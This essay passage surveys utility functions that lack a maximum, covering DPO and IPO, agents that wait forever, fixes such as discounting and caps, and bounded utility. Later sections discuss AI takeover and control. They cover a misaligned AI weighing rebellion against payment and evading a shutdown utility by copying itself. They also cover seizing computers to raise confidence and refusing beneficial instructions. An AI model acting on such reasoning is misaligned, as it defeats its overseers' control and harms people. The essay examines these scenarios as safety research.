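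The paper also proposes a replacement formula that avoids the extreme values. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) compared that formula with its own correction on a small network learning addition modulo 31. With the replacement formula, the correct answer's score grew to around 10,000 above the others, and test accuracy was lower. The scores could keep growing because the formula had removed the accidental stopping point.

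### Preferences that never disagree

Developers also train language models on human preferences between pairs of answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation (DPO) as widely used. DPO trains a model on these comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It is meant to penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, and the developer sets the strength of the penalty.

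*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that this penalty can lose all its effect. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability that people prefer one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. A difference of 5 gives a probability of about 0.993, and a difference of 10 gives about 0.99995. If people always prefer the first answer, the probability is 1, which requires an infinite difference. No finite penalty can offset that, so the best policy never gives the second answer. A model that turns finite scores into probabilities can approach that policy but cannot reach it.

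This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, there is about a 51% chance that three randomly chosen people will all prefer it, in which case DPO will treat the preference as certain.

To fix this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO, a method that replaces the unbounded reward with the preference probability, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, and people always prefer the first. DPO moves towards giving the first answer every time, whatever the penalty strength. With IPO, the best policy gives it about 62% of the time at a penalty strength of 1 and about 51% at a strength of 10. A bound is enough to guarantee an optimum here because the possible probabilities for finitely many answers form a compact set and the objective is continuous on it.

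In toy experiments with three possible answers and no language model, DPO ignored the reference model at every penalty strength tested, while IPO stayed close to it when the penalty was strong. The paper argues that older methods that fit a reward model may suffer less in practice, because training leaves the rewards finite and thus short of their theoretical optimum.

Later work found related faults in DPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a family of DPO variants can reach their lowest loss as the rejected answer's probability goes to 0, whatever the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces the preferred answer 10% of the time and never produces the rejected one. This model minimises the DPO loss, but the comparison between the two answers doesn't determine what it does the other 90% of the time.

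Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, attribute this to DPO estimating its penalty from the labelled answers alone. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers, so both probabilities can fall while the model shifts towards answers nobody has rated. Applying the penalty to all possible answers determines their relative probabilities, but only if an optimum exists, and sometimes none does. Their method, PRO, makes the penalty practical to compute by treating all the unrated answers as a single answer, and it guarantees an optimum when the developer sets the penalty's strength appropriately.

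## Can the utility function be repaired without making the agent stupid?

We test a repair by using the original utility function to evaluate what the repaired agent chooses. In the waiting game, the agent scores 1 − 1/n if it stops on day n and 0 if it never stops.

### Raising the payoff for never stopping

The most direct repair is to score "never stop" as 1, which makes waiting forever the only best plan. The agent then gets 0 under the original payoffs.

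The forum post *a utility maximizing varient of aixi 1* shows how a designer might arrive at this repair. It describes an agent that lives forever and always takes the action that leaves the highest supremum of later utility. In a toy example with the same payoffs as the waiting game, this agent waits every day and gets 0, because waiting always leaves a supremum of 1. The post rules this out by assuming that utility is continuous over action sequences, and proves that the agent then reaches the supremum.

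In the waiting game, a designer can meet this condition, which the post calls "reasonable-seeming", in two opposite ways. One is to raise the utility of never stopping to 1. The agent then behaves exactly as it did before the repair, but its endless waiting now counts as optimal. The other is to leave the utility of never stopping at 0 and lower the payoffs for stopping on very late days so that they approach 0 too. This changes the agent's behaviour, because waiting too long now lowers its payoff.

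Raising the payoff at the limit is right only if the original payoff was a mistake. If the resource is an emergency fund that protects its owner while unspent, never spending it is a good outcome, and a utility function that gives this outcome 0 misdescribes what the owner wants. But 0 is correct if the resource is food for hungry people, because food that is never used feeds no one.

### Setting a deadline

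A designer can instead forbid the agent from stopping after day N, or give every later day a payoff of 0. The best plan is then to stop on day N, as in Hutter's version with a fixed lifetime. A reader of Sudhir's question in *utility functions without a maximum* proposed an equivalent fix for Sudhir's version, allowing only values of t up to 1 − ε. The agent then picks t = 1 − ε, so if ε is 0.01, it gets 0.99, the same as with a deadline on day 100.

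In this game, the designer's choice of N determines the outcome, so a simple timer would do as well as a utility maximiser. The maximiser is more useful if payoffs can also fall. For example, if the resource started to spoil on day 7, a maximiser with a deadline on day 10 could stop on day 7 instead of waiting until the deadline as a timer would.

AIXI involves the same choice because it needs a horizon, the number of steps ahead that the agent considers. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. If the agent's lifetime is known, the natural horizon is the end of that lifetime. However, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* points out that people often decide how long to run a system based on the quality of its output. An agent in the waiting game produces nothing until it stops, so an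 agent with a deadline on day 1,000 gets 0 if its operators lose patience and shut it down on day 30.

Another option is to choose an enormous horizon and hope that the details don't matter. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* suggests one that is sufficiently large and simple to describe, such as 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, but leaves open whether the choice is marginal or central. It is central in the waiting game, where the agent would wait for a number of days that has 19,729 digits. This is almost optimal under the original payoffs, since the agent gets nearly 1. If the result still seems stupid, the problem is that those payoffs don't penalize delay.

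### A deadline that moves

The deadline has to be a fixed date. Suppose the agent always plans over a ten-day window that includes the current day. On day 1 it plans to stop on day 10, for a utility of 0.9. On day 2 the window includes day 11, when stopping would give about 0.909, so it postpones its plan by a day. It has a best plan every day, but it keeps postponing and never stops. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives a two-step version, where waiting once and then acting always looks better than acting now.

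Lattimore and Hutter describe a similar agent that can move right or up. It first moves right, planning to move up on the next step for a reward of 2/3, but at each step it prefers to move right again, so it never moves up. Programs that play games such as chess often search to a fixed depth, so they have moving horizons too. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because most strategic games don't reward this kind of delay.

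An agent can do better if it knows that its discounting is inconsistent over time and will make it change its mind. In the same paper, Lattimore and Hutter prove that a rational policy exists for such an agent. In the waiting game with a ten-day horizon, one such policy is to stop on day 10, or on day 20, 30 and so on if the agent has missed the earlier dates. On day 9, the agent knows it will stop the next day, so it waits. On day 10, its next stopping day is beyond its horizon, so waiting seems worthless and it stops, for 0.9. But stopping on days 5, 15, 25 and so on is just as consistent, and is worth only 0.8. The horizon does not determine which of these policies the agent follows.

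### Discounting

If the agent discounts geometrically, with a discount factor of γ per day, stopping on day n is worth γⁿ⁻¹(1 − 1/n). This value approaches 0 as n grows, which is also the payoff for never stopping, so a best plan exists.

To find it, compare stopping on day n with stopping on day n + 1. Waiting one more day pays if

γ × n/(n + 1) > (n − 1)/n.

Multiplying both sides by n(n + 1) gives γn² > n² − 1, which rearranges to

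n² < 1/(1 − γ).

The agent therefore waits while n² is below 1/(1 − γ) and stops on the first day that n² reaches or exceeds this value. If the two are equal, stopping that day is as good as stopping the next.

| Discount factor per day | 1/(1 − γ) | Day the agent stops | Original payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 or 11 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.97 |
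| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 or 101 | 0.99 |

The agent stops near day 1/√(1 − γ), so its payoff falls short of 1 by about √(1 − γ). To halve the shortfall, the designer must make the daily discount, 1 − γ, about four times smaller. The agent also keeps to its plan, because each passing day multiplies the value of every later payoff by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

No value of γ is best by the original payoffs, because a value closer to 1 always allows a better result. At γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the original problem returns. As γ approaches 1, the chosen plans keep improving but converge to "never stop", which is worth 0. This is why Hutter says in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that γ has to be fixed in advance, adding "(but how?)".

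Discounting can do much more damage in other tasks than in the waiting game, where nearly all the utility is available early. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) notes that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and that for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Even with γ = 0.99, a payoff of 1 on day 1,000 is worth about 0.00004 on day 1, so the agent would rather have 0.0001 immediately. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* grants that exponential discounting solves the mathematical problem of an endless lifetime, but says that it "is no real solution" because it brings back an effective horizon.

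### Discounting by age

Some discounts don't set a single time scale for the agent's whole life. Hutter considers a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) for rewards on day k of the agent's life. At age k, half the remaining weight falls within the next k days, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. He finds this appealing partly because people of age k seem to plan for about the next k years. Each date's weight is fixed, so the agent does not change its plans the way it would with a moving horizon.

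In the waiting game, this discount does worse than the geometric ones in the table. Stopping on day 2 has a discounted value of 1/6 × 1/2, or about 0.083, compared with 1/12 × 2/3, or about 0.056, for stopping on day 3. The agent becomes more patient with age under this discount, but it isn't yet patient enough to wait past day 2, so it stops then and gets 0.5.

An agent that is 100 days old when the game starts would wait until day 8 and get 0.875. The designer no longer has to pick a time scale, but the agent's age now sets it. Two copies of the same agent will therefore act differently if they start the game at different ages.

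### When the payoff grows too fast

Discounting restores a best plan only if utility grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it. Suppose stopping on day n gives a utility of 1.02ⁿ and never stopping gives 0. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.99, each day of waiting multiplies the discounted utility by 1.02 × 0.99, or 1.0098. Waiting another day is always better, so there is still no best plan. With γ = 0.98, the multiplier is 0.9996, so each day of waiting slightly lowers the discounted utility and the agent stops on day 1.

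No value of γ makes waiting a while and then stopping the single best plan. At exactly γ = 1/1.02, all stopping days tie. A little above this value there is no best plan, and a little below it the agent stops immediately with 1.02, although waiting a year would have brought it nearly 1,400. A designer who does not know the growth rate could choose a γ on either side. No fixed γ can guarantee a best plan for every payoff, because some payoff always grows by more than a factor of 1/γ per day.

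A fixed penalty for each day of waiting also fails here, because the daily gain eventually exceeds any such penalty. A deadline or a cap on utility would work. With a cap of 100, the earliest best day is day 233, when 1.02ⁿ first exceeds 100.

### Caps and ties

If utility in the waiting game is capped at 0.95, stopping on day 20 or any later day is equally good and optimal. Never stopping still has utility 0, so it is not optimal.

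What the agent gets now depends on how it breaks the tie:

- If it picks the earliest of the best plans, it stops on day 20 and gets 0.95.
- If it tosses a fair coin each day from day 20 on and stops at the first head, its expected original payoff is about 0.952.
- If it picks the latest of the best plans, the problem returns, because there is no latest one.
- If it decides again each day and waits whenever waiting looks as good as stopping, it never stops and gets 0.

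In the last case, the agent has a best plan but still ends up with the worst result available. The cap removes its reason to keep waiting but gives it no reason to stop, so it treats each choice as a harmless tie. An agent avoids this if it commits to one of the tied plans at the start or prefers the earlier of two equally good days. But that preference is itself an addition to the utility function, and here it determines the outcome as much as the cap does.

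Designers can settle ties by accident. A program that searches a list of actions for the highest utility may return the first of several tied actions, so the order of the list decides which one the agent takes. Sorting the list differently later could change the agent's behaviour even though its utility function stays the same.

Lower caps produce more ties. A cap of 0.5 makes every day from day 2 on equally good. With a cap of 0, every plan ties, including "never stop". The utility function is then constant, so it meets all the conditions for a maximum, but the agent can't use it to choose between plans.

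Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why this is dangerous. The entry asks for a utility function that would make a capable agent switch itself off and do nothing else, such as building another machine that takes over all available matter to make sure the agent stays off. Giving all outcomes equal utility would leave the agent with nothing to pursue, but the entry rejects this because it also leaves the agent's action undefined. The AI's internal systems could carry on under their own inertia, and the resulting behaviour might be coherent and harmful.

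A reader of the entry suggested a different function, which is satisfied if the chance that the agent runs a shutdown routine exceeds 99.999%. This rules out many plans, but all those that pass the threshold are tied. The reader saw that an uncooperative AI might get around it by copying itself. A plan to make a copy and then shut down the original gets the same score as a plan to just shut down. The agent needs a utility function that distinguishes between the two if it is to prefer the simpler plan.

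### Charging for delay

A daily charge, such as the 0.001 that led the agent to stop on day 32, avoids large sets of ties. With a charge of 0.01, waiting from day n to day n + 1 is worthwhile if the gain, 1/(n(n + 1)), exceeds 0.01. It does on day 9 (1/90) but not on day 10 (1/110), so the agent stops on day 10. Nine days of charges reduce its payoff from 0.9 to a net utility of 0.81.

The designer also has to assign a utility to never stopping, because the endless penalties add up to minus infinity, which is not an ordinary utility. Any number below 0.81 will do.

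A constant charge works here because the gains from waiting keep shrinking. But in Armstrong's Heaven and Hell deals, each further deal adds 1 to the total. A charge below 1 per deal leaves the agent wanting to continue, and a charge above 1 makes it refuse the first deal. The charge per deal has to rise for some number in between to be best. If the total charge for k deals is 0.01k², the net total is k − 0.01k², which is highest at 50 deals, where the total before the charge is 50. Halving the coefficient to 0.005 would double both the number of deals and the total before the charge, so the designer determines the outcome by choosing the coefficient, just as they would by choosing a deadline.

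### Rounding the payoffs

A designer can also create ties on purpose by rounding payoffs much more coarsely than a computer's number format does. Suppose every payoff is rounded down to a multiple of 0.1. Day 9 pays about 0.889, which becomes 0.8. Day 10 pays 0.9, and no later day reaches 1, so all days from day 10 on are tied at 0.9. An agent that picks the earliest of these days gets 0.9, but one that waits whenever there is a tie gets 0, as with the cap.

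The rounding rule affects which day first reaches the top level. If the designer rounds to the nearest tenth instead, with halves going up, that day is day 20, because 0.95 becomes 1. An agent that compares only today with tomorrow again stops too soon. Under rounding down, it stops on day 5, because the utilities for days 5 to 9 all round to 0.8.

The payoffs need rounding, rather than the dates on which the agent may stop. If it may stop only on days 100, 200, 300 and so on, it has fewer plans to choose from, but each is still worse than the next. Limiting the agent to a grid of actions helps only if the grid is finite.

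### When the game differs from what the designer expected

If the designer knows the payoffs exactly, most of these repairs can produce the same result. A deadline on day 20, a discount factor of 0.9974, a penalty of 0.0025 per day, and a cap of 0.95 with a preference for earlier days all make the agent stop on day 20. The repairs produce different results when the payoffs are not what the designer expected.

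Suppose the same repaired agents play two other games. In the slow game, an agent that stops before day 10 gets nothing, and one that stops on day 10 or later gets 1 − 10/n, where n is the day it stops. In the smaller game, every payoff is 10% lower than in the waiting game.

| Repair | Waiting game | Slow game | Smaller game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline on day 20 | Day 20, worth 0.95 | Day 20, worth 0.50 | Day 20, worth 0.855 |
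| Discount factor of 0.9974 | Day 20, worth 0.95 | Day 67, worth 0.85 | Day 20, worth 0.855 |
| Charge of 0.0025 per day | Day 20, worth 0.95 | Day 63, worth 0.84 | Day 19, worth 0.853 |
| Cap of 0.95, earliest day preferred | Day 20, worth 0.95 | Day 200, worth 0.95 | No best plan |

The deadline does badly in the slow game because the agent has to stop while the payoff is still rising quickly. The cap does well there, but only by making the agent wait ten times as long. In the smaller game every payoff is below 0.9, so the cap has no effect. The agent again has no best action, and the designer may not notice. Discounting and daily charges adapt better to both changes because they make the agent weigh each day's gain against the loss from waiting, although neither would work if the payoff grew by 2% a day.

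A designer who is unsure of the payoffs could combine two repairs, such as a discount and a distant deadline. The deadline would rarely affect the agent's choice, but it would ensure that a best plan exists even in cases where the payoff grew unexpectedly fast. The agent would wait until the deadline in exactly those cases, so the designer would still have to choose an acceptable date.

### Repairs the designer actually wants

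The original payoffs are a fair standard for judging a repair only if they include everything the designer cares about. If the designer would want the change even if a best action already existed, the original function was incomplete and the change corrects it. Otherwise, the change only serves to create a maximum, and any loss measured by the original payoffs is a real loss.

Discounting may or may not make the agent act badly, depending on what the discount represents. A discount factor of 0.999 leads the agent to stop on day 32, and so does a 0.1% risk each night of losing the resource. If the risk is real, the agent is right to stop then, because waiting longer would lower its expected utility. If there is no such risk and the designer does not mind delay, stopping on the same day gives up about 0.03 in utility for no benefit.

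*Universal Intelligence* says that discounting both keeps the total reward finite and expresses a preference about when rewards arrive. The paper drops discounting and instead considers only environments whose total reward is bounded. The waiting game is such an environment, but it still has no best plan. Discounting gives it one only by making later payoffs count for less. A designer who adds a discount for this purpose therefore gives the agent a preference for earlier rewards, even if the designer has no such preference.

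There are sound reasons for such a preference. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* observes that people often don't want to wait longer for good output that will be only marginally better, and that a system's chance of survival may justify a discount. It adds that the discount still introduces an arbitrary time scale. The time scale is arbitrary if the discount is chosen for convenience, but less so if it is based on a measured risk or on how much delay harms the people waiting.

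Economists have argued over whether the need for an optimum should influence what a planner values. In his contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans examined a model in which a planner adds up the utility per person at every future moment, discounted at some rate. He found that zero was the lowest rate at which an optimal plan exists, a result he discussed under the heading "Adjusting preferences to opportunities". Below zero, later utility counts for more than earlier utility, so the planner can always do better by postponing longer the enjoyment of what people have saved.

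A participant in the same *Study week* objected by extending the argument. If time also has no beginning, then in a stationary economy positive rates become impossible too, and zero is the only rate left. This would seem to mean that people have no choice about how to value the future. The participant accepted the mathematics but called this conclusion fallacious. The objection applies to AI designers as well. They have a practical reason to use a discount rate if it yields a best plan, but that is not evidence that later outcomes matter less.

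The other repairs can also reflect real preferences. A deadline makes sense if the resource expires on that date, and a daily charge makes sense if waiting uses electricity or keeps someone from being helped. A cap is appropriate for filling a tank, where anything beyond full is useless, and rounding is appropriate if nobody can detect the differences it removes. The designer can then get the right number from the tank, the electricity bill or the expiry date. When a repair exists only to create a maximum, the original goal doesn't determine the right number. In the waiting game, a later deadline, a higher cap or a smaller charge would always allow a better result.

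| Repair | What the agent does | Original payoff | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score "never stop" as 1 | Waits for ever | 0 | Nothing more, since any score above 1 has the same effect |
| Deadline on day 10 | Stops on day 10 | 0.90 | The date |
| Horizon that is always ten days | Waits for ever | 0 | The length of the horizon |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | Stops on day 10 or 11 | 0.90 or 0.91 | The discount factor |
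| Discount factor of 0.999 | Stops on day 32 | 0.97 | The discount factor |
| Discount by age, starting at age 1 | Stops on day 2 | 0.50 | The form of the discount and the agent's starting age |
| Cap of 0.95 | Stops on day 20 or later, or waits for ever if it decides daily and ties favour waiting | At least 0.95, or 0 | The cap and the tie-breaking rule |
| Charge of 0.01 per day | Stops on day 10 | 0.90 | The charge |
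| Payoffs rounded down to tenths | Stops on day 10 or later, or waits for ever if it decides daily and ties favour waiting | At least 0.90, or 0 | The grid, the rounding rule and the tie-breaking rule |

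## Do agents with bounded utility behave badly?

Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if at least one paperclip exists and 0 otherwise. Its utility is bounded, and it can easily reach the best possible outcome by making a paperclip, but it can't be certain that it has. Its camera may be faulty, or the thing it made may only look like a paperclip. Suppose each check reveals half of the faults that earlier checks missed, and the agent makes another paperclip whenever it finds a fault. The expected utility of a plan with k checks is then the probability that a paperclip exists, 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

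| Checks | Expected utility | Gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | about 0.969 | about 0.016 |
| 10 | about 0.999 | about 0.0005 |
| 20 | about 0.999999 | about 0.0000005 |

No finite number of checks is best, because one more always helps. But the agent's best plan is to keep checking forever, since a paperclip then exists with probability 1 and the agent loses nothing by never stopping.

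In the comments on *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, Armstrong described a version with no best plan. The agent gets utility 1 for making one paperclip and then turning itself off, and 0 otherwise. If it checks forever, it never turns itself off and gets 0. This has the same structure as the waiting game.

Wei Dai doubted that anyone would build such an agent. He asked why a designer would give utility 0 to an outcome where people get everything they want but the AI stays on, and suggested that dropping the shutdown condition would remove the problem. One reply was that a designer might naively see the condition as a clever safety measure, because an AI that does its task and then never acts again should not cause trouble. Dropping the condition does restore a best plan, but that plan is to keep checking forever, which a designer is also unlikely to want.

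Nick Bostrom used a similar agent in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so it would have a reason to recount them, build better sensors and acquire more computers to check its reasoning. Because it would have no other use for those resources, even a tiny increase in the probability of success would justify taking them.

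Bostrom's argument assumes that using resources doesn't reduce the agent's utility. If each check reduces utility by 0.001, the agent stops after nine checks, because the tenth would add slightly less than that. If each check reduces it by a millionth, the agent stops after 19. However, doubt may shrink much more slowly than in this example. If n units of resources leave a doubt of 1/n, an agent that loses a millionth of a point of utility per unit uses about 1,000 units, and one that loses a trillionth uses about a million. The penalty also has to apply to everything the agent might use. If it applies only to the agent's own computers, the agent has a reason to take over other people's.

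### Insensitivity near the ceiling

Besides caring too much about small differences in probability, as the paperclip agent does, agents with bounded utility can care too little about large differences in outcome. An example is an agent whose utility for an amount x of something good is U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100).

| Amount | Utility |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.095 |
| 70 | about 0.503 |
| 100 | about 0.632 |
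| 500 | about 0.993 |
| 1,000 | about 0.99995 |

Increasing x beyond 500 adds less than 0.007 to the agent's utility. The agent would therefore take 500 for certain over a 99% chance of any larger amount and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth less than 0.99, because no amount has a utility of 1 or more. If x is the number of lives saved, the agent would rather save 500 people for certain than take a 99% chance of saving everyone alive.

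This is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas discuss. To see why it is hard to avoid, suppose an agent holds a ticket that is certain to win a prize of 1. A trader offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good deal, because the agent gives up very little probability for a much larger prize.

An agent that values every unit equally accepts every swap, since each one multiplies the ticket's expected value by 9.99. After 10,000 swaps, it has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of winning anything. It has given up a guaranteed prize for an enormous one that it will almost certainly not get. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.

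The agent with the bounded function accepts three swaps and refuses the fourth. After the third, it has a 99.7% chance of 1,000, worth about 0.9970. The fourth would give it a 99.6% chance of 10,000, worth about 0.9960. It would refuse even if the new prize were a billion times larger. A designer can postpone the refusal by replacing the 100 in the function with a larger number. If that number is a billion, the agent refuses the eleventh swap.

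An agent could also approve of each swap but refuse to exchange the original ticket for the final one. It would then be neither timid nor reckless, but its preferences would be circular. Beckstead and Thomas call the problem a paradox because all three positions seem hard to accept.

Recklessness could make an AI easy to exploit. *Bounding the Long Tail*, a short preprint by Razdan, describes how someone could win an agent's cooperation with an implausible promise. Suppose an action would lower the agent's utility by 100 units, and a stranger promises 10¹⁵ units in return. If the agent gives the promise a one in a trillion chance of being true, the promise adds 1,000 units of expected utility, so the agent acts. The stranger does not have to deliver anything, and can always promise more if the agent is more sceptical. But if the agent's utility lies between 0 and 1, a promise with the same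 chance of being true can add at most a trillionth of a unit to its expected utility.

Razdan accepts that a bound blocks these offers but considers it ad hoc, since an agent could naturally value every additional paperclip equally. He prefers that the agent ignore any outcome less likely than a serious fault in its own reasoning, which might have a probability of one in ten billion. This gives a reason for the cut-off, but the result can still depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For a designer worried about manipulation, a bound is arguably the simpler protection.

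### Paying an AI not to rebel

The same insensitivity might make it easier for people to coexist with a dangerous AI. An agent with the utility function above prefers a guaranteed 70 to an even chance of everything or nothing, because the 70 has a utility of 0.503 and the gamble has an expected utility below 0.5.

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose using this by training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Their running example is the function above, U(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its expected income. Economists say this function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) because the agent's choices between gambles do not change as it gets richer.

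Suppose an AI has a goal that its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips, and believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources linearly, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation more attractive than a takeover attempt. The AI might not believe such an offer, and honoring it would be dangerous.

Now suppose that the AI has the CARA function, that a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing, and that it thinks its developers have only a 51% chance of keeping their promise. A promised payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × U(x), and rebellion is worth at most 0.5. The AI therefore cooperates if U(x) is at least 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98, and $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to an income of about 10 cents a day.

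The AI's risk aversion does not have to be set exactly. If the 0.01 in the function were 0.000001, the necessary payment would rise to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable for a very capable AI. Too much risk aversion, however, can lead the AI to steal. If the 0.01 were 1, a 99% chance of stealing $10 would be worth about 0.99 to the AI, and a 51% chance of an honest $394 only 0.51, so it would steal. With 0.01, the theft is worth about 0.09 and the AI prefers the honest payment.

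The main limitation is that the AI has to think payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI certain of being paid $800 has a utility of about 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 99.97%. But an AI could become powerful enough to be that confident, and a larger payment would then make almost no difference. Forethought acknowledges this and hopes that earlier, weaker AIs would accept payment to help make later ones safe.

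Even with bounded utility, an AI that has $1,000 would still prefer $1,001, so it will take any extra money that involves no risk or effort. If it can always safely get another dollar, it has no best action, as in Armstrong's number-naming puzzles. Risk aversion discourages the AI from seizing resources only when the attempt might fail.

### Objections to risk-averse AI

Forethought concedes that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise. An intelligent AI might therefore reason its way out of such preferences. Thornley and MacAskill reply that nothing forces it to. An agent with these preferences maximises expected utility, so it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and avoids the usual series of trades that lead to a sure loss.

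Many risk-averse agents would refuse a favourable gamble once but accept a thousand independent copies of it, which might lead them to become less risk-averse. An agent with the CARA function would refuse the thousand copies too, so repetition gives it no such reason to change. It refuses them because e^(−0.01w) turns sums into products. If adding one gamble multiplies the expected value of this term by more than 1, which lowers expected utility, adding a thousand copies multiplies it by that factor a thousand times.

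Losses are a more serious problem. The CARA function has an upper limit but no lower one. It stays between 0 and 1 as long as wealth cannot fall below zero, but at a wealth of −1,000 it is about −22,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss outweighs any possible gain. If an AI applied such a function to human welfare, it would care far more about avoiding terrible futures than about achieving good ones. Forethought warns that it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because of a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse.

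Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare. They think CARA fits better with following instructions within limits, because the catastrophes such an AI would most want to avoid are serious acts of disobedience. A designer could instead make the utility function bounded below as well. But the function would then have to flatten out for very bad outcomes, so an agent already facing such outcomes would lose little utility if a gamble failed.

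Another worry, raised in a comment on Forethought's newsletter, is that if weak AIs accept payment instead of attempting takeovers that fail, people lose a warning, and the first AI to rebel may be one that nobody can stop. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. A failed takeover would probably convince more people than a paid confession, but relying on takeovers to fail means accepting some chance that one succeeds.

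The proposal also depends on how well training generalizes. Developers can offer an AI gambles over hundreds of dollars, but they cannot safely give it a real opportunity to take over the world. They would have to hope that its caution about small gambles extends to that far larger one.

### When the utility function is wrong

A designer might also bound utility in case the utility function is wrong, hoping that the AI will at least not pursue the wrong thing too far. Whether this works depends on the kind of bound.

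Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled the problem in 2020. In their model, as Neth presents it in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the world has several features that people care about, and improving any of them uses up limited resources. The true utility function depends on all the features, but the AI maximises a proxy that depends on only some of them. If the proxy always increases with the features it includes, maximising it pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were any higher, the AI could raise the proxy further by moving resources from that feature to an included one.

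In Neth's example, people care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), and their true utility is x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. Suppose x and y both start at 3, and the AI's proxy is x alone.

| What the AI maximises | Result | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting point) | 3 happiness, 3 beauty | 6 |
| x + y, the true utility | 3.32 of each | 6.64 |
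| x | 4.25 happiness, no beauty | 4.25 |
| 1 − e^(−x/100) | 4.25 happiness, no beauty | 4.25 |
| x, capped at 3.5 | Any possible combination with at least 3.5 happiness | From 3.5 to about 6.62 |

The smooth bound in the fourth row makes no difference, because it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes that are certain. The hard cap in the last row changes the result, because it gives the AI no reason to raise happiness above 3.5. The AI could stop at 3.5 happiness and 3 beauty, for a true utility of 6.5, which is better than the starting point. But this outcome ties with 3.5 happiness and no beauty under the cap, so the AI could stop there instead.

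Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that maximising a proxy eventually causes severe harm if a compactness condition holds. For every number, the set of states that resources allow and whose true utility is at least that number must be compact. A similar condition guarantees a best action, but here it means that true utility can fall without limit if some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough.

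Neth objects that this condition does not show that harm will occur, because the omitted features may have a minimum level. For example, if the world starts with 2 happiness and 2 beauty, maximising happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any true utility function with a lower bound, although maximising a proxy can be harmful in that case too. If we rescale x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of its values, the best state is still 3.32 of each, and the AI still ends up with no beauty.

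Neth proposes a different condition. If some feature the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and every possible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present, then maximising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are now. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications will stop caring how significant they are. If no number of insignificant papers can make up for that, the department ends up worse off. The condition depends only on how true utility orders states, so bounding true utility does not change whether it holds. The result concerns the long run, and pursuing the proxy may still improve things for a while.

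Diminishing returns are more useful if the agent knows that its goal may be wrong. Armstrong considered them, among other factors, in a 2019 post, *When Goodharting is optimal*. ("Goodharting" means pursuing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what one cares about.) Suppose an AI has 1,000 units to divide between two projects, with a 70% chance that only the first matters and a 30% chance that only the second does. If each project's value is proportional to the units it gets, the AI puts all 1,000 into the first and accepts a 30% chance of achieving nothing. If each project's value is instead U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100), where x is the number of units it gets, the AI puts about 542 into the first and 458 into the second, and gets a utility of about 0.99 whichever project matters.

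This protection works because the AI has considered both possibilities. If its list of possible goals leaves out beauty, diminishing returns on the other goals will not make it spend anything on beauty while spending more on those goals still helps.

### Tests on language models

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models respond to risk by offering them a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens and a certain amount from 5 to 15 tokens. It repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the certain amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. Among OpenAI's full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the paper counts as perfect risk neutrality.

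The paper suggests that newer models are more consistent because they are more likely to calculate expected value. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context than other recent models, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that models may be moving towards the extremes of stubborn neutrality or excessive caution.

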